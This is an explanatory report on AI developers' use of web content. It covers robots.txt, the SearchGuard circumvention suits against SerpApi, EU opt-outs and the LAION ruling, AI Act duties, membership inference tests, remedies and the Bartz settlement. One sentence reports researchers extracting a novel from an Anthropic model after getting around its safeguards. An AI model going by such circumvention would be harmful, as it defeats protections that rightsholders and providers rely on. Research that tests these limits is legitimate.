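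Goldman's warning is fair, but the comparison with a lawn also helps site owners a little, because someone who walks across the grass after reading the sign may be trespassing even though nothing stopped them. Stein decided only that a robots.txt file does not work as a lock. OpenAI had not asked him to dismiss the main claims, which allege infringement in training and in output. The file may still be evidence in claims like those, for example that the owner gave no permission or that the developer had promised to stay away, as Reddit alleges against Anthropic.

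### Reddit, Google and a system that turns bots away

A site owner can also use software that tries to distinguish people from bots and blocks the bots. In July 2026, two federal courts considered one such system, Google's SearchGuard, within two weeks of each other and reached different outcomes. Google launched SearchGuard in January 2025 to keep automated programs out of its search results. Reddit and Google both allege that SerpApi, which sells data taken from those results, gets past SearchGuard by making automated queries look human. SerpApi says it supplies only what anyone can see in an ordinary browser.

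Reddit sued SerpApi and Perplexity, the AI search company, in New York, alleging that Perplexity used SerpApi to take snippets of Reddit posts from Google's results and then used them to answer its users' questions. On July 31, 2026, the court let most of the DMCA claims go ahead, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*. The defendants mainly objected that a system cannot control access to a page that any human may read. The judge compared SearchGuard, Google's anti-scraping system, to a face recognition lock that opens a house only to its residents. The judge also held that Perplexity could be directly liable for circumvention, not just as SerpApi's customer, because it allegedly set the parameters and ran the queries.

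The court rejected Reddit's claim under section 1201(b) because SearchGuard keeps bots out but doesn't limit what anyone does with the text afterwards. It also held that copyright law preempted Reddit's state-law claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition. Unlike Judge Thompson in the Anthropic case, the court did not accept getting around a technical barrier as an extra element that would avoid preemption. One state-law claim, for civil conspiracy, survived because it depends on an agreement between the defendants to circumvent SearchGuard.

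Google sued SerpApi in California in December 2025, also under section 1201. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the complaint on July 20, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, she ruled that SearchGuard is not guarding a copyrighted work when a results page contains nothing that copyright protects, and Google may not bring that claim again. For pages that also carry licensed material, such as a photograph in the information box beside the results, Google had not shown that the photographs' owners had authorized SearchGuard, because it had said nothing about the terms of its licenses.

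Google amended its complaint on August 10, this time tying SearchGuard to the copyrighted works that Google licenses, Search Engine Journal reports. Those works include song lyrics, product pictures and user posts, according to PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms*. Google also named four sources of authority: its license from Reddit, agreements with two unnamed partners, and its own privacy policy. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that the judge rejected all four on November 9. She gave Google until November 30 to amend again or face final dismissal. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that she has not ruled that SerpApi's scraping is lawful.

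| Question | Reddit's case, New York | Google's case, California |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company sue if it does not own the copyright? | Yes, if the circumvention injured it | Yes, if the circumvention injured it |
| Does the system guard copyrighted works? | Plausibly, since snippets of several sentences can qualify | Not where results contain only links, facts and other unprotected material |
| Did the copyright owners authorize the system? | Plausibly | Google alleged too little, twice |
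| Did SerpApi circumvent it? | Plausibly | Google alleged enough |
| Outcome | Most DMCA claims continue | Dismissed in July and again in November |

The cases had different outcomes, but both judges accepted that a system that admits people and refuses bots can be the subject of a circumvention claim, and that disguising a bot can amount to circumvention. The cases differed mainly on whether copyright owners had authorized the access controls. Reddit could trace its permission to the people who wrote the posts, because its members grant it rights in its user agreement. Its contract with Google limits what Google may do with the posts and requires protection against unauthorized access. Reddit had also written tens of thousands of posts and comments itself. The New York judge held that owners need not approve a particular system, as long as they have broadly authorized measures to control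 access.

It is still odd that the Reddit license helped Reddit in New York but not Google in California. Google is one step further removed from the writers, and it described the license in less favorable terms. Novaknown quotes a promise "not to enable third parties to extract and independently commercialize the licensed content," which restricts Google without obviously authorizing it to set up a technical barrier on the writers' behalf. But the two judges may disagree about how explicitly an owner must give that authorization, and an appeals court could eventually have to choose between their views.

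Google's argument is also awkward for Google, because to win it must show that its results pages are full of other people's copyrighted work, gathered in bulk by a crawler. Meredith Rose, a DMCA specialist at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, said that Google had "talked themselves into a little bit of a corner". SerpApi, which has about 42 employees, calculates that the minimum damages on Google's own count of queries would come to $7.06 trillion. A court faced with that figure has a strong reason to read the statute narrowly.

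A news publisher that protects its own articles with a similar system would have an easier case than Reddit or Google. It usually owns the copyright in what its staff write, so it can authorize the system itself, and a full article plainly qualifies as a work. A forum has to get that authority from its members. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that businesses should document who may deploy protective technology and what their partners must do. The forum where the plumber posted could document its authority with a single sentence in its terms, allowing it to protect members' posts with technical measures.

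Both cases are at an early stage, and the judges were assessing allegations rather than evidence. Even so, the rulings give a site owner in the United States a fairly clear reason to use a barrier instead of relying on a request. A barrier costs money, and it also keeps out archives and researchers unless the owner makes exceptions for them.

### When the owner says nothing

American law gives a robots.txt file little force against a crawler that ignores it, but failing to use one can weaken a website owner's case in court. The best-known example is Field v. Google, decided by a federal court in Nevada in 2006. Blake Field, a lawyer, posted 51 of his stories on his own website and sued Google for $2.55 million for showing copies of the pages through the "Cached" links in its search results.

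Google let any site owner switch off cached copies of a page by adding a "no-archive" tag to it. In Field v. Google, Field knew about the tag and left it off his pages. He also set up a robots.txt file that let all crawlers in, because he wanted Google to copy the pages so that he could sue. The court found that Google could reasonably read this as permission, and held that Field had granted an implied license. It also ruled for Google on several other grounds, including fair use.

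AI developers can use Field v. Google to argue that a publisher who could have disallowed GPTBot and didn't has agreed to training. The argument works best against an owner like Field, who knew what Google did with his pages and how to stop it. Most artists in the survey by Liu and colleagues had never heard of robots.txt, and people who posted text in 2015 could not have named GPTBot in the file because it did not exist yet. In Associated Press v. Meltwater (2013), a federal judge in New York refused to infer a license from the lack of a robots.txt file, partly because this would make owners responsible for preventing infringement. Meltwater, a news monitoring company, had copied excerpts from news sites, which is closer to what AI companies do than showing a cached page is.

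If a site owner names GPTBot in a robots.txt disallow rule, OpenAI's implied-license argument is nearly hopeless, at least for pages that GPTBot fetched after the rule appeared. But if the file names only one company's crawler, other companies can cite the omission to support their own implied-license arguments.

### The opt-out in EU law

EU copyright law has no general fair use defense, so a commercial developer that copies works without permission mostly depends on Article 4 of the 2019 directive, the general exception for text and data mining (TDM). The directive defines TDM as automated analysis that produces information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Under Article 4, the developer may keep its copies for as long as the mining requires. Owners can opt out of Article 4 but not of Article 3, the exception for scientific research.

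The owner must reserve rights expressly and, for material online, "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means." The "tdm-reservation" tag on the PYMNTS page is written for this rule. If a commercial developer mines a reserved work without a license, the owner can ask a national court for an injunction and damages, even if the developer never agreed to anything or noticed the reservation.

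Failing to opt out counts against owners in Europe, as it did against Field. If an illustrator has never heard of the opt-out and so hasn't used it, a commercial developer may mine her pictures. But the EU rule is written down in advance, so no court has to guess what she meant by not opting out.

Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* compares three national rulings, from Amsterdam, Denmark and Hamburg, that show how unsettled the form of a valid reservation is. In DPG Media v. HowardsHome (2024), an Amsterdam court held that the directive prescribes no particular technical standard, but that automated systems must be able to detect and process the reservation in practice. The publishers had named several AI bots in robots.txt but not the defendant's, which did not help their case. In October 2025 a Danish court was much less strict and accepted a ban on scraping or data mining written into an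 ordinary web page of policies. Neither the Dutch nor the Danish case concerned AI training.

### Kneschke v. LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, licensed a picture to a stock photo agency, which displayed it on its website. LAION, a nonprofit association, was building a dataset of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the open web, each paired with a description. It downloaded the pictures to check with software that they matched their descriptions, and it took Kneschke's from the agency's site in the second half of 2021. Since January 2021 at the latest, the agency's terms, written in ordinary English, had forbidden visitors to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on the site for any purpose. Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg for an injunction.

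He lost in September 2024. The regional court held that the research exception covered the download, because the dataset was free and could serve as a basis for research, even if companies also used it to train commercial models. The judges then commented on a point they did not need to decide. They thought a reservation in natural language would generally be good enough, since software, including language models, can now interpret it. The comment was not binding, but publishers welcomed it because most of them had written their terms of use long before anyone wrote a robots.txt rule for AI crawlers.

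On December 10, 2025, Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal and disagreed with the remark. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, the court held that the general exception, like the research exception, covered the download, because comparing a picture with its description is an automated analysis that produces information. The agency's terms did not defeat the general exception, since they were not machine-readable in the required sense. A machine must be able to interpret the words, not just find them, so that an automated process then leaves the reserved work alone. The court based this requirement mostly on the German legislature's explanation of its statute, which says that the rule should allow mining to run automatically.

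Robots.txt passes this test easily because its rules need no interpretation. The agency's sentence did not mention text and data mining, so the software would have had to infer that a ban on bots "for any purpose" included it.

The test depends on the technology available when the copying took place, and Kneschke did not show that software in late 2021 could have acted on the agency's terms. Wolters Kluwer therefore doubts that a court would decide the same way about a download in 2025. That doubt seems justified as far as comprehension goes, because a current model can read a page of terms and determine whether it forbids data mining. This would also take little computation, since a crawler would need to read the terms once per site, not once per picture. But terms can be hard to apply literally. The agency's ban also covered indexing, and the agency presumably did not want to disappear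 from Google. A developer may fairly ask whether a machine should obey such a ban as written or guess what its author meant. A standard with a fixed vocabulary avoids this problem.

The appeal ruling is also narrower than some reports suggest. LAION's download came before any training, and the court expressly left open whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining. The court allowed a further appeal, and Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

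A case on training has also reached the EU's Court of Justice. In Like Company v. Google, a Hungarian news publisher complained that Google's chatbot had answered a question with text resembling one of its articles. In 2025 a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether training a language model involves reproducing the works it is trained on and, if so, whether Article 4 covers that reproduction. It also asked whether a chatbot's answer can infringe a publisher's rights and who is responsible for an answer that a user prompted. The Court of Justice's answers bind the courts of every member state.

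If the Article 4 exception covers training, owners can keep their works out of lawful training sets by reserving their rights. If it doesn't, developers need a license for every protected work they train on in the EU, even if the owner never reserved any rights, and a robots.txt rule matters much less.

### What the AI Act and its code of practice require

A photographer has to sue to enforce the directive, but the EU's 2024 AI Act adds a duty that a public authority enforces. Article 53(1)(c) of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the models behind the main chatbots. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for using state-of-the-art technology to identify and respect reservations under Article 4 of the directive. The duty took effect in August 2025, but providers have two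 more years to comply for models already on the market. It also applies to open-source models, although the Act exempts them from some other paperwork.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers under the AI Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gives photographers and publishers no claim of their own, so they can complain to the Commission but cannot make it take action.

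Independent experts drafted a code of practice, published in July 2025, that providers can sign to show that they comply. Its copyright chapter turns the general duty into specific commitments. Signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it, and to respect other machine-readable protocols that standards bodies have adopted or that rightsholders widely use. The Commission has been drawing up a list of these protocols. Signatories also promise not to get around paywalls and similar barriers, to exclude sites that courts or public authorities have recognized as persistent large-scale infringers, to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and to give rightsholders a contact for complaints.

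OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign still have the same duty under the AI Act and must show that they meet it in some other way.

A signatory that runs a crawler like GPTBot in Europe has therefore promised a regulator that it will follow rules that Stein treated as mere requests. The commitment covers only crawlers that a signatory runs, or has others run for it, to collect training data. It does not cover a developer that downloads a ready-made archive, although the statutory duty is broader and may still apply. It also does not cover a page fetcher such as ChatGPT-User if the fetcher collects nothing for training.

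The largest open question is whether the duty applies to models trained outside Europe. Under a recital in the Act's preamble, any provider placing a model on the EU market should meet the duty wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains from training under weaker copyright rules. But copyright is territorial, and copying in Virginia ordinarily breaks no European copyright law. A provider could argue that its policy complies with EU law because EU law did not apply to the copying. Recitals guide the interpretation of a statute but do not create duties by themselves, so the Commission would have to defend its reading in court.

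### One crawl under both systems

The forum's robots.txt file disallows GPTBot but lets most other crawlers read its threads. If GPTBot ignored the file and copied the plumber's answer in the United States, the forum would have no claim under section 1201. The plumber would still have an infringement claim, subject to fair use, and the forum would still have any contract claim that its terms gave it.

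In the EU, the same disallow rule could make the copying unlawful without any contract or notice. A statute gives the signal legal force against strangers, which clear wording alone cannot do. The AI Act also lets an official ask to see how a developer's crawlers treat the file, even when no single author has lost enough money to sue.

The forum would still face the objection that Article 4 refers to a reservation by the rightsholder, who is the plumber, not the forum. Kneschke's case raised a similar issue, because the stock agency had written the terms he relied on. A court might accept that members have authorized the forum to reserve their rights, especially if the membership terms provide for it. Google has so far failed to satisfy an American judge on much the same point about SearchGuard. Most people who post online use somebody else's website, so under either system their protection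 may depend on what that website's terms allow it to do for them.

OpenAI can also obtain a copy through Common Crawl, whose bot the forum's robots.txt allows. The directive does not specify whether a rule that names only GPTBot reserves the work against OpenAI wherever it finds a copy, or only keeps GPTBot away from one address. An owner can avoid this argument by reserving the work against all text and data mining, in a form that stays with the work when somebody copies it. Robots.txt cannot express such a general reservation, and its rules do not stay with the copy.

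## Detecting a breach, proving it and getting a remedy

Suppose the administrator of the plumber's forum asks a chatbot why a heating system keeps losing pressure, and the answer resembles a thread on the forum. The forum's terms forbid AI training and its robots.txt file disallows GPTBot. To act, the administrator has to find out whether a developer copied the thread, where it got the copy and whether it trained a model on it. Some of this evidence is available from outside the company, but evidence of training mostly isn't.

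### Logs, planted text and repeated passages

The forum's server logs record the time of each request, the page, the visitor's IP address and the name the visitor gave. They are good evidence that somebody copied a page, especially if the address is on a developer's published list. Reddit relies on such records against Anthropic, and Judge Thompson cited 100,000 alleged bot visits when she sent the case back to state court, as Rijo reports. But the logs don't identify a developer that got the thread from Common Crawl or a search scraper, and they don't show what happened to a copy afterwards.

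Planted text can link a copy to its source. Genius did this with its pattern of apostrophes, and mapmakers used to draw streets that didn't exist. Seiden and colleagues gave each crawler different facts and could then tell which crawlers supplied which chatbots, but they studied live retrieval. A chatbot that repeats a planted fact may have just looked it up, so the repetition is evidence that the text was used, but not that a model was trained on it.

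A more elaborate method hides a statistical pattern, or watermark, in the wording of a whole dataset. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) reports very strong statistical evidence of the watermark in models fine-tuned on the marked data, with little loss in text quality. Fine-tuning favors the method because the marked data makes up a large part of what the model learns from. The owner must add the watermark before anyone copies the data, so the method can't help with threads already in circulation.

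Long passages that a model repeats word for word are probably the easiest evidence for a judge to understand, and they are hard to explain unless the model trained on the text. The New York Times attached 100 examples to its complaint against OpenAI, which replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and misleading prompts to get them. In January 2026, researchers at Stanford reported extracting nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from one of Anthropic's models after getting around its safeguards. Harry Potter is all over the internet, and models memorize text that appears many times in their training data. But the plumber's answer may have appeared there only once, so a model that trained on it would most likely give similar advice in other words.

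### Statistical tests for training data

Researchers have therefore looked for subtler traces. A language model assigns a probability to each word of a text, and these probabilities tend to be slightly higher for texts it was trained on. A membership inference test combines these probabilities into a score and treats the text as training data if the score is above a threshold.

Researchers often rate these tests by AUC, the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For evidence in court, a more useful figure is the share of training texts a test catches while wrongly flagging only 1% of other texts.

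*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. It matched the training texts with outside texts of similar wording and, where possible, similar quality and date. The best tests, including one of the oldest and simplest, reached an AUC of 0.68, and the average for the 15 that needed no labeled examples was 0.58. The tests did much better on curated sets of math problems, where the more effective ones reached AUCs of up to 0.90, but few publishers own such material.

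When Shi and colleagues used less carefully matched training texts, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down. In a lawsuit, experts for the publisher and the developer could choose different comparison texts and get very different results from the same test.

Weak results might just mean that the tests are bad at finding a trace that exists. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, examined this by repeating a stage of training for a small OLMo 2 model that covered 50 billion word fragments (tokens). They randomly chose one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents to add to the training data. The developer's original run, which had otherwise used the same data, showed what the model would have been like without the added documents, a comparison that no outsider has for a commercial model.

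Even with the twin, the test caught only 3.8% of documents the model had been trained on once, with a 1% false alarm rate. A refined version caught 8.8%. If a publisher tested 100,000 articles and a developer had trained on 200 of them, the test would, at the 3.8% rate, correctly flag about 8 articles and wrongly flag about 998. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged articles would have been in the training data.

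In theory, the plumber's forum would do somewhat better than most. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the test caught 52% of them. But that result depended on the twin. Across all document types, the test with separate thresholds caught 16.5% with the twin, 8.2% with a similar model retrained from the same recipe, and 2.8% with an earlier published version of the model. Repetition also raised the detection rate, from 6% of academic papers that the model had seen once to 79% of those it had seen eight times, although the second figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

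Detection works much better for collections, because small differences add up. With the twin, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the added documents. With the retrained model it took 14 pairs, and with the earlier version 87. A large platform can test thousands of documents, but an author with one book can't. The platform would also need similar documents that it knows the developer never had, such as unpublished drafts. Without them, it could easily be misled. Academic papers that the researchers had kept out of training also became more predictable after the model trained on other papers, and this shift was larger than the effect of training on a particular paper.

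Tests work better on models fine-tuned on a small dataset. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 across six datasets. On one dataset, its method caught 19.8% of training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of texts that were not in the training data. A publisher therefore has a better chance of detecting that a startup fine-tuned a model on its archive than that a developer included the archive in a huge training run.

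A developer could also weaken the evidence in advance by training on reworded text. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on text that other models had reworded. The average AUC of a set of membership inference tests fell from about 0.68 to about 0.58, although the models learned the content about as well as they did from the original text. More thorough fine-tuning left a stronger signal, with AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 even after rewording. The researchers conclude that these tests are not enough on their own for a copyright case. That seems right for a single work, but a well-matched test of a large collection could at least help persuade a judge to order the developer to open its files.

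### What a lawsuit can uncover

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents and testimony from the other through discovery. Ertan and colleagues note that the fair use ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic rested entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. The writers who sued had originally complained in 2024 about Books3, a known dataset of pirated books. Discovery then showed that Anthropic had also downloaded at least seven million copies from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), which nobody could have learned by questioning Claude.

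Evidence from one case can help plaintiffs in another. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a magistrate judge ordered Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata of its datasets from the two libraries, along with unredacted briefs from Bartz. But courts limit what evidence plaintiffs can obtain. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026) reports that a year later a magistrate judge refused to let authors and publishers suing Meta obtain evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic about torrenting, licensing and the market for AI-written books.

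Reddit and Anthropic have been disputing in 2026 how Reddit's lawyers may inspect Anthropic's training records. Reddit has to connect visits in its own logs to posts in Anthropic's datasets. Because some of its claims concern users' privacy, it also has reason to look for posts that users later deleted. Anthropic has a legitimate interest in keeping its data sources and methods from a company that licenses data to its competitors. Courts usually handle such conflicts by letting a few lawyers and experts search the data under confidentiality rules, often on a computer the developer controls.

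The terms on which a plaintiff can inspect training data can determine what it can prove. In the New York Times case, OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the publishers' experts could search its training data. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the experts' search results on one of them. The company recovered most of the files but not the folder structure, and the experts had to redo much of their work. The publishers said they had no reason to believe the erasure was intentional. A plaintiff that can only send search terms to the developer's staff has even less control over its evidence.

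Even in court, answers can be slow to arrive. Law360 reports that in October 2026 the judge in the music publishers' case complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of AI output were in dispute. Discovery also costs far more than most individual claims are worth, and a plaintiff needs a plausible complaint before discovery begins, so the forum must already have decent evidence to get better evidence.

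### Disclosure laws in the EU and California

Lawmakers can require developers to publish some of this information without a lawsuit. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. In a template issued in July 2025, the European Commission asks them to name the main public datasets, describe their crawlers and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list fewer domains.

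The plumber's forum might find its domain in such a list, though a small site probably wouldn't. The list wouldn't show which threads the developer took, so it would be useful mainly as a reason to write a letter or sue. If the developer got the thread through Common Crawl, the summary should name the archive but wouldn't identify individual sites within it.

Compliance has been uneven. Some of the first summaries covered open models, including Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and Apertus, from a group of Swiss institutions, whose developers had already published most details of their training data. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect in August 2025, and critics soon pointed out that it had published no summary. The Commission could not impose fines for another year, so developers risked little by waiting.

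California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to train generative AI systems that have been released or substantially modified since 2022 and made available to Californians. The summary must cover, among other things, the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the collection dates, and whether the data includes copyrighted or licensed material.

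OpenAI and Anthropic both posted documentation that describes broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed data and material from users or contractors, but does not list the websites. A forum owner would learn from it only that the companies train on public web pages, which was already widely known. AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary", so this may well be enough to comply. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forced the company to reveal trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general unfair competition law.

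Neither law lets an owner ask whether a developer used a particular work and get a reliable answer, which would help owners most. In December 2025, French senators proposed a bill under which courts would presume that a developer had used a work if there were signs that it had. The developer, which has the records, would then have to prove otherwise.

### What a successful claimant can recover

If a forum proves that a developer breached its terms, contract law aims to put the forum in the position it would have been in if the developer had kept the promise. For a no-AI-training clause, that usually means the license fee the developer should have paid. Reddit can point to its licenses with Google and OpenAI as evidence of the price. The plumber's forum has never sold a license, so it might recover very little.

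Copyright law offers more to owners who registered their works with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of publication. They can choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The award is per work, however many copies the developer made. Hardly anyone registers forum posts, so statutory damages are rarely available for them. Owners who registered too late can recover only their actual losses and the infringer's profits from the infringement.

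| Remedy | Who can get it | Likely size | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract damages | A party to the contract that proves a loss | Usually the unpaid license fee | None |
| Statutory copyright damages | An owner who registered in time | $750 to $150,000 per work | None |
| Injunction | A claimant who shows that money would not be enough | No payment | May stop further copying or certain outputs |
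| Deletion | A copyright owner, a regulator or a party whose contract provides for it | The value of the data, plus retraining if it covers the model | May end its use |

Injunctions are harder to get than many owners expect. Music publishers asked a federal court to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics while their case went on. In March 2025 the judge refused, partly because the publishers had not shown that money could not make up for any harm to the licensing market. Anthropic had already agreed, without a ruling, to keep filters that prevent Claude from reproducing the lyrics.

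A data owner can realistically hope to get a dataset deleted, but getting a model deleted is much less likely. The Copyright Act allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies, and a model that has memorized a work might count as one. No American court appears to have applied this power to a large language model. The Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum delete its face recognition models, but that was in a consumer protection settlement with a small company. A judge would have to weigh the owner's loss against the harm of destroying a product that millions of people use, and might well prefer to award money.

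### The Bartz settlement

The largest recovery so far came from a case that involved no breach of contract. On July 20, 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to the $1.5 billion settlement of Bartz v. Anthropic. The Associated Press article *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them.

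Anthropic had a strong reason to settle. Judge Alsup's fair use ruling did not cover the company's library of pirated copies, so it faced a damages trial without its main defense. Statutory damages for 482,000 books would have been at least $361 million and could in theory have reached $72 billion. The settlement payment of $3,000 per book is four times the statutory minimum.

The pirated copies also made it practical to sue on behalf of all the owners at once, because lawyers could check the pirate libraries' catalogs against copyright registrations. Millions of files dropped out because they were duplicates, lacked a standard book number or contained books that nobody had registered in time. A class action over no-AI-training clauses would be harder to organize, since contracts differ between authors and most are with publishers, not developers.

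Because Alsup had accepted the scanning of purchased books, Anthropic owed about $3,000 for a novel it had downloaded as a pirated file, but nothing beyond the purchase price for one it had bought and used for the same training.

TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that Martínez-Olguín rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large. According to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*, the lawyers received about $101.5 million, which is just under 7% of the fund. Payment is slow even after a victory. Claimants who disagreed over how to divide a book's payment got 60 days, starting in the autumn, to submit further information, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

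The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the files it took from the two pirate libraries, but not to destroy or retrain its models. Some authors opted out in the hope of getting more. According to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*, Anthropic argues that a three-year time limit bars their claims. That argument illustrates the danger of a breach that stays hidden for years. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to pause discovery* (2026) reports that the company has also asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to postpone discovery into whether it uploaded parts of the books while downloading them. Pitts is due to hear Anthropic's motions to dismiss on December 17.

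### A developer's calculation

Splitting the owner's chance of success in two makes the comparison between breaking a term and complying with it more useful. The expected cost of a breach is then *d* × *w* × *L*, where *d* is the chance that the owner detects the breach and sues, *w* is the chance that the developer then loses, and *L* is the award. The cost of complying is the price of a license or the value the developer would lose by leaving the data out, whichever is lower.

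The table's inputs are all illustrative. For books, the award is the $3,000 from Bartz and the license costs $35, roughly the price per book in the hypothetical $5 million deal for Cambridge's catalog. The platform charges $60 million for a license, and leaving out its data would cost the developer $50 million.

| Claimant | *d* | *w* | *L* | Expected cost | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
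| One author with a registered book | 1% | 30% | $3,000 | $9 | $35 |
| Class action covering 480,000 registered books | 50% | 30% | $1.44 billion | $216 million | $16.8 million |
| Platform suing over its website terms | 80% | 30% | $60 million | $14.4 million | $50 million |
| Platform with a signed contract and audit rights | 95% | 80% | $60 million | $45.6 million | $50 million |
| The same, with agreed damages of twice the fee | 95% | 80% | $120 million | $91.2 million | $50 million |

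The developer has little financial reason to respect a single author's wishes, because the author would have trouble detecting a breach and few lawyers would take a $3,000 case. A class action doesn't change the award per book or the developer's chance of losing, but it makes a suit 50 times as likely, which raises the developer's expected cost per book from $9 to $450.

The platform can detect a breach much more easily, but contract damages limit what it can recover. If the worst outcome for a developer is paying the fee it would have paid anyway, any chance of avoiding payment makes it financially better off not buying a license. Under the terms, it would still leave out data worth less than $14.4 million to it, so the terms best protect the platform's least valuable data.

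Audit rights let the licensor, or an accountant it appoints, inspect the developer's records, but a developer that only crawls a public site has not agreed to an audit. Audits make detection more likely, and the licensor doesn't have to rely on public remarks, as Fastcase partly did against Alexi. A signed contract also makes the developer more likely to lose in court. In the example, these changes bring the expected cost of a breach close to the cost of complying but not above it. Agreed damages of twice the fee push it above, though American courts refuse to enforce an agreed sum that looks like a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss.

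The results are sensitive to *w*, the developer's chance of losing a suit, which the pending fair use rulings could change greatly. Suppose a news publisher has 100,000 registered articles and sells licenses for $10 million. With the minimum award of $750 per article, an 80% chance of a suit and a 30% chance of losing, the developer's expected cost is $18 million, so it would buy the license. If courts treated such training as fair use and the developer's chance of losing fell to 5%, its expected cost would be $3 million, less than the price of the license, so it would not buy one.

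The calculation leaves out the cost of defending the case, which a developer pays even if it wins. If the defense costs $5 million and the chance of a suit is 80%, this adds $4 million to the expected cost. That would matter little to a company with billions in revenue but would be significant for a startup the size of Ross.

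## From separate clauses to an industry standard

Shops that take credit cards follow private rules for storing card numbers. Five card companies agreed on a common version in 2004, and banks write it into their contracts with shops. A shop that refuses to follow them can lose the ability to take cards, so the rules had force long before Nevada wrote them into a statute.

Data owners' terms would need similar support to become a norm that AI developers follow whether or not a particular owner could sue. Owners and developers need a shared vocabulary, so that the same words mean the same thing at every company. Developers that refuse to comply have to face consequences, which usually requires a gatekeeper like the card networks. Buyers of AI tools can add pressure by asking suppliers for proof of compliance, and a law that refers to the standard can bind companies that never agreed to it.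 Several groups have been working on these parts since 2024, mostly separately.

### The AI Preferences working group

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the robots.txt standard, set up an AI Preferences working group in January 2025. According to the charter on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, the group's task is to define a vocabulary for preferences about AI and a way to attach those preferences to content. The group expected to finish by September 2025.

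After a two-day meeting in July, the working group had reached reasonable agreement on most of the vocabulary, according to *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025), an update from Open Future, a European think tank whose Paul Keller co-edits the draft. But members could not agree on a category for AI use, as opposed to training. In September the group issued a last call, the final request for objections before a draft moves on, and several participants objected to the whole approach.

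IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains the main objection to refusing "AI" as a whole. AI is a technique, so refusing it is something like refusing the Python programming language. Search engines use AI at nearly every step, as do translation and accessibility tools. The group decided that publishers should instead state preferences about purposes, such as training a model or showing search results.

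The definitions have kept changing since then.

| Version | Training | Use in AI answers | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Training or fine-tuning a foundation model | Generating output that a system shows to its users | Output that links to the source and contains only verbatim excerpts |
| August 2026 | Training any model used to generate synthetic content | No category | Directing users to the source, with excerpts but no summaries |
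| September 2026 | Training a generative model, but not a model for exclusively non-generative tasks | Giving a page to a generative model, unless the user supplied it directly | Much as in August |

By March 2026 the group had removed many of the contentious terms and was aiming for what its chairs called a minimum viable product, according to minutes from the IETF (2026). The category for AI answers was missing from the August draft but returned within four weeks. Two participants had argued for the category at an April meeting, citing data indicating that crawling for AI answers was replacing traditional search traffic and sending small publishers fewer visitors.

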